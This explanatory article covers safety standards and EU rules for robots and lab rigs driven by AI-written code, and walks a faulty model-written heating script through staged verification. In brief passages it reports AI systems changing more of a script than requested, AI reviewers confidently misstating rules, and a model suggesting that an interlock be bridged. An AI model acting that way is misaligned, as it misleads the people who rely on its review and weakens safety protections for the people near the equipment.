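ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, requires an emergency stop and a separate protective stop that guards and sensors can trigger. When someone operates the robot with hand controls at reduced speed, it may move at no more than 250 mm per second, and only while that person holds a three-position switch in its middle position. The robot stops if the person lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. The 2025 edition states the required reliability of safety functions in more detail than the 2011 edition and also covers cyberattacks that could affect safety.

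Whoever builds the application has to assess its risks as a whole. If people share the space with a moving robot, the assessment includes limits on how hard the robot may press or strike them. The new edition refers to collaborative applications rather than collaborative robots, because an arm that is harmless with a foam block in its gripper can be dangerous with a scalpel. So a script that changes which tool the arm picks up may require a new risk assessment, even if every movement stays the same.

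### Machine learning in safety functions

The Machinery Regulation replaces the EU's 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. An amendment the EU adopted on 8 July 2026 changed how the regulation deals with AI but did not change that date.

The Regulation has stricter rules for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". An example might be a camera system that learns to recognize hands and stops a saw. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must assess such systems, so the manufacturer can't simply declare them safe. There are also requirements for the design of self-evolving control systems:

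- They must keep the machine within its defined task and space.
- They must record data on their safety-related decisions, which has to be kept for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at any time.

No machine or operator may change safety settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

Cristal Standards (2025) points out in a blog post that the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it's unclear whether the term covers a model that stopped learning before the machine was sold. Most models in machines are of that kind.

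The July amendment moves the detailed requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, such as those on data quality and human oversight, from the EU's AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission must write them so that they apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protections uncertain in the meantime. They imagine a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognize a person, with no record that would let the driver find out why.

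"Limbo" seems a little strong. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the existing health and safety requirements still apply in full, and Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) reports the UK government's view that few machines are likely to count as high-risk for now. But Ståhl and Romani have a point about records, because even where the Regulation requires a machine to log its decisions, the log is only for showing national authorities that the machine complies. The forklift driver would have no right to it under that rule.

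These rules have little effect when a model writes an ordinary movement program, because moving a plate isn't a safety function. It is less clear how they apply to a file that limits the speed of an arm controlled by an AI. The Next Web suggests that whoever writes such a file for the Model Hardware Standard may have written a regulated safety component. That could be true if the file is sold separately and people rely on it for protection. Even then, the special assessment for self-evolving systems presumably wouldn't apply, because a fixed speed limit involves no machine learning.

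The Regulation also exempts machines specially built for research and meant for temporary use in laboratories. A commercial liquid handler probably doesn't qualify, but a home-made rig may. Researchers often use models to program such rigs, which may have only the interlocks they thought to add.

### May a model write the safety logic?

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the main standards seem to forbid using a language model to write control logic. Under the Regulation, an error in that logic must not lead to a hazardous situation, whether a person or a model made the error.

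ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, distinguishes between AI that runs inside a safety function and AI that only helps to develop one. IEC 61508 requires development tools whose output ends up in the finished program, such as compilers, to have documented behavior and evidence that they behave as documented. This requirement would be hard to meet for a language model, because nobody can specify exactly what it will write. It is more realistic to treat the model's code as a draft from an unknown programmer and put it through every review and test that the required safety integrity level calls for.

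Equipment makers' products suggest a cautious approach, which is to let a model rewrite the movement program but not the safety program. Safety controllers typically keep the safety program separate from the ordinary one, protect it with a password and give it a signature that changes after any edit. Universal Robots also protects its arms' safety settings with a password, and an ordinary robot script can't alter them. This approach fails if someone gives the model the password.

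Leveson and Turner argue that safety is a property of the whole system, not of its software, because "there will always be another bug". They would presumably object to any design in which one program is the only protection, whoever wrote it. Formal verification can help, but it missed most of the changes that Dantas and colleagues deliberately introduced.

Having a language model write the safety logic also saves little time. The logic for a door, a reset button and an emergency stop may be a dozen lines, and vendors sell certified blocks for most of it. Reviewing and testing it takes far longer than writing it. A model is probably more useful as an extra reviewer, for instance to look for a door that nobody connected to the stop.

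### What interlocks don't protect

Most interlocks protect people and machines, not samples or data. When the earlier heating script left samples at 75 °C overnight, a thermal cut-out set to 110 °C would not have tripped, because the heater was working normally. Similarly, a door switch does not stop a script from pipetting into the wrong well.

Interlocks cover only the hazards someone foresaw. A relief valve sized for a pump's flow may be too small for the gas from a runaway reaction. A model that writes new procedures every week can expose a rig to hazards its builder never considered, so the risk assessment has to cover everything the model could command, not just the first experiment.

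People also bypass interlocks. A spare key left in a door switch, or a wire across two terminals, makes an open door register as closed. The Machinery Regulation requires protective devices that are not easy to bypass, but someone under time pressure can usually do it with a screwdriver. A language model could inadvertently encourage this. If a user asks why a machine reports "door open" when the door is closed, the model may suggest bridging the switch to test it, and the bridge may still be there a month later.

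The Regulation describes a special mode for maintenance that requires an open guard. This mode disables all other modes and allows dangerous movements only under reduced risk and while someone holds a control. A script shouldn't be able to select this mode.

A hardware stop, like a software one, can come at a bad moment. A reaction that gives off heat may need stirring and cooling throughout, so the emergency stop should cut only the heater and the feed pump. The Regulation requires an emergency stop to work without creating additional risks, and it forbids a machine from dropping what it is holding. The installer can check this by pressing the button during a physical dry run, when the arm is fully extended and gripping a dummy part of the right weight.

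## Taking one script from first draft to unattended running

Suppose a chemist asks a language model for a script that heats a stirred flask to 60 °C and then adds 2 mL of a reagent at 0.5 mL per minute. The flask holds 50 mL of ethanol and stands on a hot plate, with a temperature probe in the liquid. A pump draws from either of two bottles through a valve. The reagent is on port A, and port B has plain ethanol for rinsing the tubing. The model writes this:

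```python
stirrer.start(300)
hotplate.set_temperature(160)
time.sleep(300)
valve.select("B")
pump.dispense(2000, rate=0.5)
hotplate.deactivate()
```

These six lines contain six faults:

- The setpoint is 160 °C instead of 60.
- The script waits five minutes instead of reading the probe.
- Port B has the rinsing ethanol, not the reagent.
- The pump takes milliliters, so 2000 means 2 liters.
- The hot plate's library has `off()` but no `deactivate()`.
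- If any line raises an error, nothing switches the heater off.

The example and its timings are made up, so what follows about the flask is reasoning and not measured data. A laboratory could take the script through eight stages, roughly in order of cost:

| Stage | What must be true before moving on |
|---|---|
| Written specification | It gives every value, limit, source and safe state, and its author hasn't seen the code |
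| Static check | Every name exists in the installed library, and every number is within the limits for this flask |
| Software dry run | The script runs to the end, and its log matches the specification |
| Sandbox | The script behaves correctly with normal readings and with each simulated fault |
| Physical dry run with water | Pumping starts only at 60 °C, and only bottle A gets lighter, by 2 grams |
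| Reduced-power run, with a person at the stop | The heater and pump go off after every failure the person causes |
| Attended runs | Enough runs in a row have succeeded, and someone has tested each product |
| Unattended running | A hardware cut-out works without the program, and the laboratory can afford the failures that remain |

### Writing down the job

The chemist's request leaves out most of what a checker needs. A fuller specification might be:

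- The flask holds 100 mL and contains 50 mL of ethanol, which boils at 78 °C.
- The liquid must reach 60 °C before the addition and never exceed 70 °C.
- The pump adds 2.0 mL from port A at 0.5 mL per minute, and never more than 5 mL.
- After the addition, or after any error, the pump and heater go off and the stirrer keeps running.

The limits matter because a model can't check a value against a limit it hasn't been given. In the Keithley project, ChatGPT's code rejected any wiring mode other than the two that exist. But its functions for setting measurement ranges didn't check their inputs, because Fébba and colleagues hadn't given ChatGPT the allowed values.

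Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, tested how well AI reviewers find bugs without a specification. One function had the 30-minute and 45-minute fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped. Three of four AI reviewers missed this in all five runs, and Claude confidently described the swapped values as the official rule. Tests written from the real rules caught every planted bug in the study, although the comparison favors the tests because whoever wrote them already knew where the bugs were. Still, the port B error is the same kind of fault, since a reviewer can't tell from the script what is in the bottle.

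### Checks with nothing switched on

The static check finds `deactivate()` immediately. It also rejects 160 °C and 2,000 mL, but only if it uses the specification's limits rather than those of the hot plate and pump.

The software dry run gives another chance to catch the wrong volume, because at 0.5 mL per minute the log shows the pump running for 4,000 minutes instead of 4. On the real equipment, the flask would overflow after 100 minutes. If the hot plate's stand-in is Python's ready-made `Mock`, it accepts any method name, so a call to the nonexistent `deactivate()` would pass. Building the stand-in from the real library with `create_autospec` prevents this.

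In the sandbox, say the simulated liquid warms by 5 °C per minute from 22 °C. It is at only 47 °C when the five minutes are up and the pump starts. Next, the tester makes the simulated pump fail, and the heater stays on. After these repairs, the script looks like this:

```python
try:
    stirrer.start(300)
    hotplate.set_temperature(60)
    wait_for_probe(60, tolerance=1, max_minutes=30)
    valve.select("B")
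    pump.dispense(2.0, rate=0.5)
finally:
    switch_off(pump, hotplate)
```

`switch_off` tries to switch off both devices, even if one raises an error. Five faults are now fixed, but the script still draws from the wrong bottle.

Many pumps and hot plates have no simulator. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a system that turns written protocols into device instructions and accepts an automated step only if it passes every check that applies to the device. If the device has no simulator, a step that passes the static checks is given the highest level. This rule is workable, but the highest level then means much less for devices without a simulator than for devices with one. For a device as simple as a hot plate, a short stand-in simulator is worth writing.

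### Water first, then the real liquids

For the physical dry run, the operator fills the flask and both bottles with water and weighs each bottle before and after. Bottle A should lose 2 grams. Instead, bottle B does, and the last fault comes to light. If the operator had weighed only the flask, the run could have looked perfect. (Weighing the flask is also less accurate, because warm water evaporates.)

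The water takes longer to warm up, since 50 mL of water needs about twice as much heat as 50 mL of ethanol. The slower warm-up makes water a good test of the temperature wait, but a poor guide to how long the real job takes.

The water run can also introduce a fault. A meter of tubing with a 1.6 mm bore holds 2 mL, so unless someone flushes the line afterward, the entire first dose will be water instead of reagent.

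The reduced-power run uses the real liquids, with the heater at half power and a target of 40 °C. A person stands at a hardware stop. At half power the ethanol warms by about 2.5 °C per minute, so if the heater failed to switch off at 40 °C, the person would have about 15 minutes to press the stop before the ethanol boiled. In separate tests, each with the heater on, the person then unplugs the pump's cable, kills the program and presses the stop. Killing the program is the hardest test, because only a watchdog timer or a separate cut-out can then switch the heater off. The heater must also stay off when the connection or the power returns.

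Attended runs use full power and the real temperature, with someone in the room who can reach the stop.

### Which check catches which fault

This table shows each fault as if it were the only one in the script and every earlier check had missed it. Like the rest of the example, the table is based on reasoning, and another laboratory's checks could do better or worse.

| Fault | Static check | Software dry run | Sandbox | Water run | Reduced-power run | Attended run |
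|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function | Yes | Yes, unless the stand-in accepts any name | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 liters instead of 2 mL | If the limit suits the flask | If someone reads the log | If the flask can overflow | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed wait | If a rule forbids it | No | Yes | If someone logs the temperature | If someone logs the temperature | If someone logs the temperature |
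| No shutdown after an error | If a rule requires it | With a simulated error | With a simulated error | If someone causes an error | Yes | Only if something fails |
| Wrong bottle | With a list of bottles | If someone compares the log with a list | If the bottles have contents | With separate weighing or dye | If someone watches the bottles | If someone tests the product |
| 160 °C | If the limit suits the liquid | If someone reads the log | Yes | Yes | If the run keeps the script's setpoint | Yes, perhaps after the ethanol boils |

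The wrong bottle has no plain "yes" in its row because the pump works the same way whichever liquid it is moving. Port B is a real port, the volume and rate are correct, and the two liquids look alike. The other faults eventually produce an error, a wrong temperature, a flood or a heater that stays on, all of which ordinary equipment can show.

A static check can help if it has a list of what each bottle contains. One rule in *AEGIS* requires the diluting liquid to come from the correct reservoir. The language models caught violations of this rule even when the script chose the source in one function and used it in another.

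It also helps if the script names the liquid instead of the port, as in `valve.select(port_of("reagent"))`, and looks up the port in a list that the operator confirms before each run. Someone can still swap the bottles after the water run, when replacing two bottles of water with two bottles of clear liquid. Scanning a barcode on each bottle catches a swap, but detecting a bottle refilled with the wrong liquid requires testing the liquid or the product.

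### What a reviewer should read first

A person should read the script after the static check has caught the trivial mistakes and before anything moves. It is probably best to start with how the script ends, asking of each line what would still be on if the script stopped there. Next come the numbers and their units, then the sources and destinations, and then the waits. The rest of the code can come last, because clumsy code there is rarely dangerous. Copying the expected values from the specification onto paper first (60 °C, 2.0 mL, 0.5 mL per minute, port A) helps the reviewer look for those values instead of judging whether the script's own values seem reasonable.

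Reviewers miss many faults, even in short programs. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 students, academics and developers write one short program themselves and produce another with a language model, then planted faults in both programs and in a third that the participants had never seen. Participants found 88.5% of the faults in their own code, 80% in the code they had produced with the model and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. They spent twice as long on the unfamiliar code as on their own.

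Ordinary reviewers probably do worse than these figures, because the participants had been told to look for faults. Ten of them admitted that they had checked the model's code only superficially earlier in the experiment, and one described stopping as soon as the tests passed.

A colleague who has never seen the flask script will probably miss more slips than the chemist who requested it. But the chemist may misread the job in the same way the model did, and a colleague working from the specification may avoid that mistake. It makes sense to have both of them read a script that will run unattended.

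The reviewer's experience matters too. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) found that beginners understood model-written code in only 32.5% of tasks, so a new student can usefully weigh the bottles but shouldn't be the only reviewer.

Checks written by a model need the same scrutiny as its code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged short model-written statements of what a function's result must satisfy. They judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall, and poor ones lowered accuracy while raising confidence. For the flask, a model might add a check that the pump delivered the requested volume, but this check would pass after the pump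 had delivered 2 liters.

Omissions are probably even harder to notice. In the coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only 2 of 14 developers caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. The study is small and isn't about equipment, but a missing shutdown may be overlooked for a similar reason, since nothing in the script shows that it's missing. This is another reason to review the end of the script first.

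An AI reviewer can help, preferably after the person has finished their own review. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), developers found a median of 50% of the planted problems whether or not they started from ChatGPT's review. ChatGPT's review listed 42% of the problems on average, and the developers who started from it added very little, mostly commenting on the lines it had flagged.

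AI reviewers have improved since then. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested them on bugs that people had found in real software projects. The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of the bugs in public projects, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. Results were much worse on a large company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the wider project. AI reviewers are likely to have the same difficulty with laboratory scripts, because much of the information they need is about the physical setup on the bench. They also sometimes trusted misleading comments in the tests, so a line reading `# port B: reagent` could lead them to miss that a script draws from the wrong bottle.

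### AutoLabs and the limits of self-checking

A model can also review its own work before a person sees it. The best-documented laboratory example is AutoLabs, from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. It turns plain-language requests into instructions for Big Kahuna, a large liquid-handling robot. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2026) tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, using GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models.

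AutoLabs has two kinds of self-check. In one, the model works through a checklist that includes units, delays, plates, solvents and transfers. In the other, it looks for any kind of mistake, up to five times. The checklist was better at correcting the steps than the open-ended review, but worse at correcting the amounts. The open-ended review reduced the error in amounts by over half in most set-ups, though it also added unnecessary steps.

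Panapitiya explained that the check can repeat until the system is "confident that the protocol contains no remaining errors" (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Inside AutoLabs*). That confidence is a reason to stop checking, but it doesn't show that the errors are gone. A checklist can also be wrong for the equipment. The AutoLabs checklist requires liquid volumes in microliters, which is right for Big Kahuna, but with the flask's pump the same rule would change a correct 2 to 2000.

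The self-checks were weakest on things the request hadn't mentioned. When an experiment needed a cooling step that the request left out, about half of the procedures omitted it, compared with almost none when the request included it. Stating a step in the specification therefore seems to prevent more omissions than another round of self-checking.

An expert, a systems engineer who knew the robot well, improved most of the results but overlooked missing stirring commands in one experiment and caps and stirring speeds assigned to the wrong plates in another. Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that such details are easy to miss when an expert is concentrating on the chemistry. Three data scientists and software engineers who knew little chemistry also used AutoLabs, answering its questions without correcting its mistakes. On the simpler experiments, their procedures were less accurate than those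 AutoLabs produced when told to use its own judgment. The size of the benefit from expertise is uncertain because there was only one expert, but a person who approves each step without understanding it isn't much of a safeguard.

PNNL released the procedures in stages. All five from the expert's sessions loaded into the robot's software and ran in simulation mode, with the arms still. Two have run on the real robot.

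### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the flask script has the same chance *p* of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a streak would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact version, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is better for short streaks:

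| Clean runs in a row | 3/*n* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

If the laboratory can do six runs a day, 30 runs take a week and 300 take ten weeks. The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the runs alone can't show that. For a cheap reaction, 30 clean runs may be plenty, because losing one flask in ten would just be a nuisance. If each flask contains a month's work, even a 1% failure rate may be too high.

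Runs are often not independent. Ten runs in one afternoon share the same bottles, tubing, calibration and operator, and the hot plate may still be warm from the previous run. With the original five-minute wait, the first run of the day might start pumping too early, while the next nine passed because the plate was already hot.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they treat a patient several times. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* pools three trials in which children had repeated treatments and none had a related adverse event. The study calculates the upper bound for three levels of correlation between treatments of the same child. A common adjustment divides the number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs in each group and *r* is the correlation within a group. For 30 flask runs, ten on each of three days,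 it gives:

| Correlation within a day | Equivalent independent runs | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 42% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

Nobody can measure the correlation from runs that all succeed, so it is better to spread them over different days, operators and bottles.

A run should count as clean only if someone checked the temperature log, the volume and the product. With the wrong bottle, the flask script could finish 300 times without an error and never make the product. Similarly, when a study reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for it, in how many patients and for how long.

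Ordinary runs also reveal little about rare events. Three hundred runs in which the pump stays connected don't test what happens when it disconnects. So the person at the stop causes failures on purpose, and a heater needs its own cut-out no matter how many runs have succeeded. The first unattended run should be short, over lunch rather than overnight.

### When to go back a stage

A pass applies only to the script and equipment that the laboratory tested. If something changes, some of the stages have to be repeated:

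| Change | Stages to repeat |
|---|---|
| A model edits the script, even slightly | Static check and everything after it |
| A new model version takes over writing a fresh script for each job | Every stage, starting with the specification's test cases |
| New firmware or a new library version | Static check, software dry run and sandbox against the new version, then the water run and the three deliberate failures |
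| A different flask, bottle size or length of tubing | Specification and static limits, sandbox, water run and reduced-power run |
| A bottle or device in a new place | Bottle list, static check and water run with separate weighing |
| A different liquid | Specification and static limits, sandbox, reduced-power run and attended runs |

The script goes back to the static check after even a small edit, because models sometimes change more than the user requested, as when ChatGPT dropped the absolute values from the Keithley program. Someone first compares the old and new files line by line, and can reasonably skip the remaining checks if the model only corrected a comment.

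A new model version doesn't affect a finished script that nobody has edited. But if the model writes a new script for each job, clean runs with the old model's scripts are weak evidence about the new model's scripts, so the count in the 3/*n* rule should restart from zero. The count should also restart after any repair that follows a failure, because the earlier runs tested a different script.

The checks can also change. The camera scores that *AEGIS* gave to normal wells roughly doubled from one day to another, so *AEGIS* recalibrates at the start of every run. An update may also make an AI reviewer better or worse. A laboratory can keep the specification and the original flask script, with all six faults, and give both to the reviewer again after each update to see which faults it still finds.
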